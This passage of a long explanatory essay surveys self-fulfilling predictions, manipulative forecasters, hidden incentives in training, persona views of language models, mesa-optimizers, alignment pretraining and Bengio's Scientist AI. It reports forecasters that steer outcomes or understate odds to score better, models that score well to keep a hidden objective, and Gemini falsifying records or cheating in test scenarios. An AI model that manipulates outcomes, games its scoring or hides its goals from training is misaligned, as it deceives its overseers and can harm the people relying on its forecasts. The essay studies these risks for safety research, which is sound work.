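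The distinction still affects what a predictor would do to the bank. Repeated revision stays at 0.30 if it starts from what would happen without any forecast, but ends at 0.95 if it starts from a rumor of 0.60. The process doesn't select for failure in either case. An explicit search might instead list both fixed points and choose the one with the smaller expected error, which is always 0.95. Demski's FixDT also chooses among fixed points, but by their utility. The claim that accurate predictors will steer the world depends on ranking the fixed points by how predictable they make the outcome. Without that ranking, predictors could still do a lot of damage, but they would have no general tendency toward predictable outcomes.

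The follow-up post suggests asking for a forecast of what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast. For the bank, that forecast is 0.30. Other proposals keep the results of a system's deployed predictions out of its training.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports an early test of whether ordinary training methods exploit such effects. The paper calls an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't.

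In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easier to predict. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now in return for a smaller one later. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this.

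The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the surviving learners often made the false prediction that helped them later. The scoring had not changed, but the selection step kept whichever learners were doing well, including those benefiting from their own earlier predictions.

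The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point on the next move. A learner rewarded only for the current move should therefore defect. Basic learners did, but population-based training often produced learners that cooperated.

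Part of the reason is that selection judged learners over several moves. But cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every move. Krueger and colleagues suggest that cooperating learners had usually cooperated on the previous move too, so they were collecting the reward for it. They tested this without selection, using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Its current move couldn't change its previous one, but the two were correlated, so cooperation looked about as good as defection. Causal decision theorists see the same mistake in taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

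Krueger and colleagues also tried swapping the learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's earlier moves benefited a different one. This brought the unwanted behavior close to the level of basic learners in both tests, although in one setting with only ten learners they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The swaps didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones. There, population-based training raised accuracy faster and also changed the users faster. It changed them more than basic training did at the same accuracy when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

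These experiments used tiny models in environments that the researchers designed to contain the incentive. They show that changing the training method can reveal the incentive even when the scoring stays the same, but not how often this happens in practice. More recently, Hudson trained predictors in a small simulated environment that rewarded manipulation and found that a scoring method in which predictors compete could remove manipulative behavior they had already learned. This worked faster and more completely than taking away the incentive.

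### Medical predictions

A prediction can also fulfill itself when training doesn't reward the model for influencing the outcome. Medical researchers usually train prediction models on old patient records, and doctors then use the predictions to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) explains that doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, for whom they expect treatment to be futile.

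They give a hypothetical example of how this kind of rule could go wrong. A medical center has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, and then treats only patients with a good outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumors are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

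The following numbers are invented to fit this case, with 100 patients in each group. The usual measure of how well a model separates patients who survived from those who died is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

| | Survivors with slow-growing tumors | Survivors with fast-growing tumors | AUC |
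|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| The model decides | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Twenty patients die within six months because of the model, and its AUC rises. A 2023 preprint of the same paper, by van Amsterdam and colleagues, describes simulations in which the AUC of harmful models rose by more than 0.1 under fairly ordinary conditions.

A calibration check, which compares how often events happen with how often the model predicted them, would reveal that something had changed, because the model predicted 50% survival for the second group and only 30% survived. The usual response is to retrain the model, which would then predict 30% and be accurate for as long as nobody treats these patients. Retraining would make the model stable, but it would also remove the gap between predicted and actual survival, which was the last sign of the harm.

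Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for simple models like this one, that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have improved anything. Either doctors made the same decisions as before, or the decisions they changed made no difference. A model whose predictions get worse after its introduction may therefore have helped. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to the hospital. If high-risk patients get follow-up care and stay healthy, the model's warnings will look like mistakes.

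The same problem is most serious in predictions about patients in a coma. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss cases in which doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome, so the patient dies. Some of these patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prediction operative if it changes only how the outcome comes about, and transformative if it changes the outcome. When a patient dies after doctors withdraw life support, the death doesn't show whether the prediction was operative or transformative.

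Such a rule can also outlast the facts that justified it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a treatment that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. If ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't show the improvement, because none of them receive ECMO.

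Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors have access to a model and comparing how their patients do. They also recommend models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment. Such a model could have shown that radiotherapy raised survival from 30% to 50% for fast-growing tumors and did nothing for slow-growing ones.

### Forecasting each option separately

Separate forecasts for each option solve the radiotherapy problem because the model has no incentive to influence which treatment the doctors choose. They don't solve the same problem for a forecaster trying to get a good score. Suppose a company can launch version A of a product, with a 0.6 chance of success, or version B, with a 0.1 chance. It asks a forecaster for each version's chance of success, launches the version with the higher forecast, and can score only that forecast.

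| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Version launched | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | A | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | B | 0.09 |

The forecaster does better by understating A's chance of success. The company then launches a different product, one that will probably fail and is therefore easier to predict, and never tests the false forecast about A. In the company's records, the forecaster will appear to have excellent calibration.

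As Hudson explains, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule makes a single forecaster reliably honest if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike.

One solution is to give up symmetry and reward the forecaster when the product succeeds. But the company then has to specify how much it values every possible outcome, which is often the hardest part of giving an AI system a goal. Another solution is to choose at random some of the time. If the company launches B with probability 0.01 whatever the forecasts, and divides each score by the probability of the option taken, the forecaster's expected penalty is the sum of the errors for A and B. The forecaster then no longer gains by lying about A. However, the company has to be willing to launch a bad product occasionally, and few people would accept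 this when the options are medical treatments. If the probabilities are very small, training a model this way also takes a huge amount of data.

Hudson proposes scoring two forecasters by how much more accurate each is than the other. The company uses the more favorable of the two forecasts for each version. If both forecasters are honest, each has an expected score of zero. Suppose the first reports 0.05 for A and the second reports 0.6, the true probability. The company launches A, and the first forecaster's expected error is 0.5425 against the second's 0.24, so the first loses by about 0.30. If both report 0.05, either can win by about 0.30 by switching to 0.6. Exaggerating B doesn't work either, because the company would launch B and the forecaster who exaggerated would score worse. Making the outcome more predictable no longer helps a forecaster, since it makes the task equally easy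 for the opponent.

Hudson proves that the company will then choose the best option in every equilibrium, that is, whenever neither forecaster could do better by changing only its own forecasts. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. The company must also stick to its rule when the forecasts disagree and ignore the less favorable one. The result guarantees an honest forecast only for the chosen option. A forecaster could report 0.3 for B without penalty, because the company would still launch A. A rule that instead deliberately picks options the forecasters disagree about would make them honest about every option, but a tiny random error could then decide what the company does.

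The method also assumes that forecasts affect the outcome only through the option the decision-maker chooses. The bank example violates this assumption because depositors react to the forecast itself. Suppose two competing forecasters both announce 0.30, and depositors will panic if either announces 0.50 or more. If one switches to 0.95, the bank will probably fail, and that forecaster will outscore the other by an expected 0.4225. In this case the method would reward a forecaster for starting a bank run, even though it removes the incentive to manipulate a company.

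## Whether a model that predicts agents is itself an agent

A language model mostly predicts text written by people with goals, whereas a regulator's forecaster predicts events such as bank failures. To predict the next move in a chess game or the next line of an argument, it helps to work out what the player or writer was trying to achieve. If a program then carries out the predicted moves, its behavior may look just like that of someone pursuing a goal. People who disagree about whether such a model is an agent are often discussing different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

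| Claim about a language model | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Developers trained it to predict. | A record of the training method |
| It represents agents in order to predict them. | Internal activity that tracks a character's beliefs or goals, and that changes the predicted behavior when researchers alter it |
| It produces an agent's behavior when a program carries out its outputs. | Tests in which the model and its scaffold reach a result despite obstacles |
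| It has goals of its own. | Behavior that aims at the same results whichever character the text calls for, and that changes when its effects change |

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example that helps to separate these claims. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing this requires some representation of David's ambition, but it is no reason to think the model wanted the job. If a scaffold had emailed the reference to a real employer, however, it would have hurt a real Linda's chances whether or not the model wanted the job.

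### What the training method leaves open

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander distinguishes what training selects for from what the trained system does. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing arithmetic isn't thinking about having children. He argues that people confuse the two when they say a language model can't think or have goals because it only predicts the next word.

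His example from inside a model is how it predicts line breaks. When lines have a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters are already on the current line. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents this count as a position along a spiral in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the line width by what amounts to rotating one spiral against another. Training for prediction produced this mechanism, but nobody could have guessed it from the term "next-token predictor".

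Alexander's argument removes a bad reason for denying that models have goals, but it doesn't give a reason to think they do, since a spiral that counts characters is a way of measuring text and not a goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that predicting a text perfectly can take more ability than its author had. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as "8,633 = 89 × 97". The page's author could have started with 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that sees only "8,633 =" has to factor the number, which is much harder. Scientists who write up an experiment can copy the result from their notes, but a model has to work out what the result would have been.

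This shows that training on human text doesn't by itself limit a model to human ability. It leaves open how close any real model gets to perfect prediction. A system could also become extremely good at factoring numbers without having a goal that the factors serve.

### Characters and the model behind them

In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that GPT models were simulators rather than agents, genies or oracles. According to Astral Codex Ten, earlier writers had sorted possible AIs into those three types. Agents pursue a goal without further instructions, genies carry out an order and wait for the next, and oracles answer questions. A simulator can produce the behavior of any of the three, depending on the text it is continuing. It can also write both sides of an argument, and it will drop a character when the scene ends, even if the character's goals are unfinished.

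In 2023, Murray Shanahan and two colleagues described chatbots as playing roles, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers the player's questions. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. The chatbot was producing what someone who had thought of an object might say, without having settled on one at the start as a person would have.

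Marks and colleagues extend this view to today's assistants. They suggest that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code that nobody asked for can make it express a wish to harm people, since someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways too. The same training doesn't have this effect when the user asks for insecure code, because writing it is then following instructions.

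In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and it is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded this goal. The model seems to have filled in what an AI character with a secret would hide.

It remains unclear whether there is any agency besides the character's. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views:

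- **The masked alien:** the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them.
- **The operating system:** the model runs the character without any aims of its own, much as the laws of physics don't use people for their own ends.
- **The router:** post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. If training rewards keeping users engaged, for example, it might pick whichever character does so, even if no character has that aim.

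Two reported observations support different answers. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued them as part of a data file, as a base model might. This counts against a hidden agent that is always active. In the other test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide the model's task, with heads meaning a probability problem and tails meaning planning to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's own words with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

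A forecaster shouldn't expect heads just because tails would be unpleasant. If the Assistant's preferences caused the skew, they influenced a prediction about someone else's coin toss. Post-training might instead have made any text that leads toward mass poisoning less likely, without any preference about the toss. The same pattern appeared in many variants of the test, but Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle where the agency lies.

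### Planning a rhyme

The clearest evidence that a language model can represent a later result and work toward it comes from an experiment with rhyming poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it began that line, its internal activity included representations of "rabbit" and another possible rhyme, "habit".

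Because this could have been only an association with carrots, the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green", which doesn't rhyme. The representation of the last word therefore shaped the words before it.

Picking a rhyme first and building the line around it can naturally be called planning. A model would need to do this to predict poems well, even if it had no interest in poetry, because human poets often write this way. The experiment shows that the model represents a poet's goal and uses it to select words, but not whether the model would pursue that goal outside a poem.

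### Drawing a word and choosing one

A language model's output comes from a random draw, whereas a plan usually ends in a choice. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that the draw adds variety without making the model the author of what it writes. On this account, a morally responsible agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. Someone who breaks a promise can later recognize having done so, but someone who hurts a bystander during a seizure hasn't acted in this sense. Keshet thinks language models meet neither requirement. This includes models that write several solutions and keep the most common one, because they select by frequency rather than by the reasons for each solution.

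Keshet is right that randomness doesn't make an output a choice. Developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and it would be strange if that changed whether the model was an agent. But randomness doesn't prevent choice either, since a shopper who tosses a coin between two brands of butter has still chosen to buy butter. Whether an output is a choice depends on why the model assigns the probabilities it does.

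Keshet's argument assumes that models learn from human text and are sampled only after training. This fits base models better than assistants, because in reinforcement learning developers sample the model's outputs during training and reward the ones that work. The premise that models have no thoughts that mean anything to them is also disputed, since it rests on arguments by John Searle and Stevan Harnad that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. In any case, moral responsibility requires more than acting for the sake of a result, since people don't blame a cat for stalking a mouse.

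### Functions and goals

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) offers a less demanding test, based on how a system learned. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because hearts exist as a result of having done so. A heart can perform this function badly, but it has no goals. Butlin thinks AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, likewise has a function but no goals. During training, AlexNet labeled a picture, and the training algorithm compared its label with the correct one and adjusted its parameters. The label had no effect on which picture came next, so AlexNet could not learn to choose labels for their later effects.

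Butlin contrasts it with a program that learned to play Atari games from their scores. That program estimates the value of each action and, after each move, shifts the estimate toward

reward now + γ × (value of the best action in the next situation)

Suppose γ is 0.9. Opening a door scores nothing but leads to a room where the best action is worth 10, while picking up a coin scores 2 and leads nowhere. The estimates approach 9 for the door and 2 for the coin, so the program learns to open the door for the later reward. Butlin says that a system has goals, and is an agent, if it learned its behavior through a process like this. The process has to be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and promote some kind of feedback over a series of steps.

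By this standard, base models aren't agents, because their outputs during training don't affect the text they receive next. A base model that looked ahead to possible later words, for example to plan a rhyme, still wouldn't be an agent if it did so only to predict the next word better.

An awkward consequence is that a network trained to copy the Atari player's moves would not be an agent, even if its parameters ended up identical to the player's. Butlin accepts this. On his view, calling something an action is partly a claim about why the system came to do it, and the copy opens the door only because its training data contained that move. This seems reasonable as an account of where behavior comes from, but it is less useful for predicting what a system will do next, since the two networks would do the same thing in every situation.

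Butlin's test also differs from asking whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A program that learns which slot machine pays best will change machines when the payouts change, but Butlin generally excludes such programs because playing one machine doesn't alter the situation they face next. He includes the Atari player even after developers have frozen its parameters. If someone then reversed the joystick, it might keep pushing left to go left, like the thermostat that cooled a cold room after someone rewired it.

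### What post-training changes

Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict example responses that show how an assistant should behave. This is still prediction, and it uses the same log loss as pretraining. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for responses it writes itself.

The difference shows up when most writers are right about something but many are wrong. Suppose that 60% of web pages about a certain mushroom correctly call it poisonous and 40% call it safe. The best predictor of these pages gives "poisonous" a probability of 0.6. If a program draws answers from that predictor, 40% of users will be told the mushroom is safe. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers will push the probability of "poisonous" toward 1.

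| Probability of "poisonous" | Correct answers to users | Expected log loss on the web pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 1.85 |

After this training, 0.99 is the probability that a policy takes a rewarded action, and no longer an estimate of what people write. Training on whole responses also meets Butlin's conditions, because each word becomes part of the input for the next and the reward depends on the complete sequence. By his account, reinforcement learning can therefore turn a predictor into an agent, but only gradually, as rewards explain more of what it writes.

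Google DeepMind found that reinforcement learning was not the stage that mattered most for whether Gemini behaves well. Its interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, and gave them supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The resulting models scored much like the finished products on tests covering moral dilemmas, harmful requests, awareness of being tested, and cheating on a programming task. The team had not expected this and cautions that it may not apply to other models.

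So the kind of training that makes a system an agent in Butlin's sense may not be what determines how it treats people. A supervised model can learn to reproduce goal-directed behavior from examples, as the network that copied the Atari player did. The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning had little effect on Gemini's abilities, since the tests measured conduct rather than skill.

### An optimizer inside the model

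Training could also produce a mesa-optimizer, a model that does its own search when it runs. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and his coauthors, explains how training on varied tasks might lead to this. A network that only has to cross one maze can memorize the turns. Memorizing millions of different mazes would take far too many parameters, but a general method for searching a maze takes few. Training tends to favor compact solutions that work on many tasks, so it may produce a network that searches.

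A search needs an objective, and training doesn't set this directly. Suppose the exit is the only green thing in every training maze. A network that searches for the exit and one that searches for green things will get the same score, but they will behave differently in a maze with a red exit. Hubinger and his coauthors also describe a more worrying case, in which a model has an objective that differs from the training score and knows that training would change it. Such a model might score well for the time being to keep its objective.

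The argument describes conditions that make learned search more likely but does not prove that it will occur. Search also takes computation, so rules of thumb may do better when a model has to answer quickly.

When a predictor uses search, the objective can come from the text it is predicting, as in the simulator view, rather than being fixed. For example, a model might search for winning moves to predict a grandmaster, and use the same search to find losing moves when predicting a parent who is letting a child win. Reinforcement learning is more likely to attach one objective to the search permanently, because it rewards the same kind of result across many different texts.

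### Stories about AI in the training text

If an assistant is a character, what people write about AI could affect how it behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four 6.9-billion-parameter language models whose training text differed in how much it discussed AI. For two of the models, they added artificial documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly, making up about 1% of the training text. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, one of which was always harmful but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

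| Text about AI in pretraining | Harmful choices, situations like those in the added documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples did more than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to situations that the new documents hadn't covered. Part of the effect remained after post-training. When all the models had the same post-training and a prompt to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

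After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text, so models don't simply adopt the behavior described in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behavior early in training may make it easier for post-training to remove.

These questions are about what an AI assistant would do, and a model answers them with its prediction. If a scaffold carries out the answer, the prediction fulfills itself. People's fears about AI work like a forecast that causes a bank run, but more slowly, because they enter the training text and then shape the AI. However, the models were small, and choosing between two written options isn't the same as acting over many steps. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) belongs to the same line of research, which also includes rewriting unsafe documents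 as safer stories before a model is trained on them.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such effects can be fragile. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about AI dispatchers who assign ships to trade routes. In one version of the text, the dispatchers follow a charter of fairness rules, and in the other they maximize profit. The researchers then trained each resulting model on 8,192 example decisions in which both motives favored the same ship. When the motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

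The researchers then repeated the last stage but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with decisions that clearly favored the opposite motive. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time.

This makes sense if training works partly by updating a guess about what kind of dispatcher the model is portraying. The 8,028 ambiguous examples fit both motives equally well, so they leave the guess where the documents set it. If each of the other 164 were twice as likely to come from a profit seeker as from a charter follower, together they would favor profit by 2¹⁶⁴ to one. An ideal reasoner comparing only these two motives would have concluded that the dispatcher was a profit seeker. The models moved in that direction but not as far.

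In conversation, the model that had mostly stopped following the charter still described and endorsed it about as readily as before. Baines and colleagues saw a similar split when they trained a different model with reinforcement learning instead of example decisions. In its written reasoning, that model sometimes quoted the charter word for word before picking the cheapest option anyway. A model can therefore represent and even endorse a motive without acting on it, so what an assistant says about its values is weak evidence of its goals.

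### Misbehaving in a scenario it considers artificial

The tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned earlier are a different example of behavior that depends on the story a model takes itself to be in. In one of Google DeepMind's invented situations, a clinic with incomplete patient records was about to be audited, and the model could either invent the missing data or let the clinic fail. In another, it had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints but could cheat by opening the file that contained the number.

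Developers often worry that a model will behave better when it notices a test, making the results too optimistic. Gemini's rate of bad behavior was hardly lower when it clearly treated the situation as artificial in its reasoning. As *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* notes, its behavior depended instead on whether it saw the situation as a trap or as a puzzle whose designers wanted it to break the rules.

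The researchers found an association but didn't show that these interpretations caused the behavior. If the interpretations did cause it, the model could also mistake a real company's records for a puzzle and falsify them for that reason, without any lasting wish to falsify records.

### Whether acting makes a model worse at predicting

In 2024, turning a model into an assistant appeared to damage its ability to predict. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with assistants built from them using human feedback. The assistants were worse at predicting nine collections of text, including conversations with chatbots, and remained worse after further training on the same kinds of text.

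The assistants had become very good at predicting their own output. While writing, an assistant gave its most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for a base model. When the researchers generated 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-token sequence appeared, on average, in 60 of an assistant's 100 answers. Li and colleagues think such repeated phrases act as an outline that keeps a long answer on track. They also found that an assistant's internal activity contained more information about its next few words than a base model's did.

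That last result is weaker evidence of planning than the rhyme experiment. An assistant's next words would be easier to predict even if it had no plan. In the rhyme experiment, the researchers changed the planned word, and the line changed with it.

Li and colleagues suggested that the trade-off may be fundamental, because an agent benefits from making its own future actions predictable, while a good predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty in other people's writing. The mushroom example shows why the trade-off holds for a single probability, which can't be both 0.6 and 0.99. But a model that can tell a web page from a user's question can give 0.6 for the page and 0.99 for the user, as long as it has enough capacity to keep the two separate.

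Later models seem to do something like this. When Claude Opus 4.6 continued the request for a cat poem as a data file, it behaved like a base model despite far more post-training than Llama 2 had received. Marks and colleagues report that this is typical of text outside the chat format. They described the style of the continuations but didn't measure log loss, so newer assistants may still predict somewhat less accurately than their base models. The 2024 results are best read as applying to the models and training methods of that time.

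### Brains and Cartesian agents

Alexander compares language models to brains on the grounds that both learn by predicting what comes next. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that brains predict but argues that they do it for a different reason. Even a bacterium, with no nervous system, swims toward food by responding to changes in its surroundings. Nervous systems later added reflexes that keep an animal breathing and upright, and newer parts of the brain adjust these older circuits instead of replacing them. Prediction lasted because it helped animals act. Language models developed in the opposite order, learning to predict text before developers adapted them for control.

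This worked as well as it did because the people who wrote the text were themselves trying to bring about outcomes. They wrote computer programs, repair manuals and court rulings, and corrected many of their mistakes before publishing. A model that predicts such text picks up methods that it would have taken a very long time to discover by trial and error.

The paper calls the resulting systems Cartesian agents, after Descartes's division between mind and body. The model produces text, while a separate scaffold stores the system's memory, controls which tools are available, carries out commands, and determines when to retry or stop. The two can exchange only text or similar symbols. In an animal, by contrast, hunger, fatigue and the feel of a slipping foot affect decisions continuously without being put into words.

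The division makes these agents easier to supervise, because developers can log every command and block the dangerous ones. It also makes them sensitive to details that shouldn't matter, such as how the scaffold words an error message. The same model may succeed with one scaffold and fail with another, so a test with a poor scaffold can make the model look less capable than it is.

The scaffold also makes it harder to say which part is the agent, since persistence after a failure can depend on both the scaffold and the model. If an attempt to delete a file fails, the model may keep proposing other ways, but a scaffold that allows three attempts will stop after the third. The combined system can therefore behave like an agent even if the model only predicts what a determined person would try next.

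*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes two ways of moving away from this design. Developers can leave planning and forecasting to the model while people make the decisions, or they can train the model itself to manage its memory, recover from errors and decide when to stop. The second approach may produce agents that handle unfamiliar situations better, but it would also move more of what makes the system an agent from readable code into the model's parameters.

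## Predictors trained without a stake in outcomes

Long before there were language models, people proposed AI systems that would leave decisions to humans. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. In his terms, a tool calculates which action would best achieve a goal and shows the answer to a person, while an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a similar system that only answers questions, called an oracle. He warned that an oracle might manipulate people into asking easier questions, or change the world so that its answers were easier to get right.

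### Why tools become agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would turn such tools into agents because agents are more useful. Drivers, for example, want directions only as a means of arriving. Human supervisors also slow programs down. If a supervisor accounts for half of a trading program's decision time, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. Once the program is good enough, the supervisor may also add more errors than they remove. Gwern thinks this happened around 2007 in chess between human-computer teams.

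Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because a system that chooses which data to examine and which experiments to run can learn more from the same amount of work. And since an agent can always choose to only answer questions, it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The economic argument has held up well, given how many developers now run language models as agents. The argument about learning is less convincing, because language models learned much of what they know from fixed collections of text, and a separate program can choose what text to add.

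Even a tool that never acts could give advice that leads to an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan that uses its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that developers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one, because AI systems tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective.

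### Recording who said what

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build a system of this kind, which he calls Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design and argue that it would be safe. They think language models pick up goals by imitating people who have goals and through post-training that rewards answers for their effect on whoever rates them, and the design is meant to block both.

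The proposal changes the training data to avoid imitation. A program would convert each source into true-or-false statements and mark most of them as things somebody said. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that announces that its product is safe. The data would record that the company said so on a certain date, and whether the product is safe would remain a separate question. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as facts.

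Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose half of all products are safe, and companies call their product safe 95% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't. Then:

P(the company says "safe") = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.875  
P(the product is safe, given that the company says so) = 0.475 / 0.875 = 0.54

A language model trained on company statements learns how likely a company is to make a given statement. A Scientist AI predictor should give either that probability or the probability that the statement is true, depending on the question. To train it on the second kind of question, the design includes a model called the Explainer, which generates statements that might account for a record. For every record that someone claimed x, the Explainer must generate the statement "x is true", and the predictor must give that statement a probability.

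The training targets come from Bayes's rule. The prior gives some probability to every causal model of the world, with more for simpler models, and is updated on the whole dataset D. The target for a statement y in a context x is the posterior probability P(y | x, D). Nobody can calculate this exactly, so a neural network approximates it, and its loss is zero only if all its answers match the posterior.

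Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers follow the evidence and don't depend on the effects that giving them would have. An honest predictor can still be mistaken. More computation should bring the network closer to the posterior, but the posterior itself can be wrong if the data are poor.

### Forecasting its own effects

The second part of the design is consequence-invariant training. Developers may not reward, rank or select predictors based on what happens, or what they expect to happen, when someone uses the answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out deploying several versions of a predictor and keeping the most accurate, which is how the regulator in the earlier bank example ended up with a forecaster whose announcements caused bank runs. Developers may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as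 ordinary records.

The predictor can still learn what its answers would do. For the bank, a well-trained predictor would answer:

P(failure | do(announce nothing)) = 0.30  
P(failure | do(announce 0.30)) = 0.30  
P(failure | do(announce 0.95)) = 0.95

Training compares these answers with the posterior, which depends only on records that already exist. An answer of 0.50 to the last question would increase the loss because it is inaccurate. Whether a bank fails after the predictor's release has no effect on that loss.

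Announcements of 0.30 and 0.95 would both be accurate here, so accuracy doesn't settle which to make. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as choosing the announcement with the lower predicted risk of harm. They also use the predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold calculates how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, log(p / (1 − p)), compared with giving no answer. For an announcement of 0.95, the log-odds of a bank failure rise by 2.94 − (−0.85) = 3.79. If the limit is 1, the scaffold withholds that answer but would release an announcement of 0.30, which causes no increase.

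This solution works well for the bank but less well for the hospital that gives extra care only when the predicted risk of death is above 70%. In the hospital's case, no forecast is accurate once it is announced. Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can then choose a forecast that is as close as possible to accurate. That is again 70%, which leaves most of the patients to die without extra care. If the hospital also gives no extra care when it gets no forecast, the guardrail wouldn't block the 70% forecast, since releasing it is no worse than withholding it. Bengio and colleagues do say that cases where withholding a forecast is risky need a separate analysis.

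### A walk that any forecast can steer

Accuracy alone can't prevent steering, as another of their examples shows. A marker moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor announces for it, as long as that is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every announcement in this range is accurate, so a predictor could drive the marker toward position 5 by announcing 0.75 whenever it is to the left of 5 and 0.25 whenever it is to the right.

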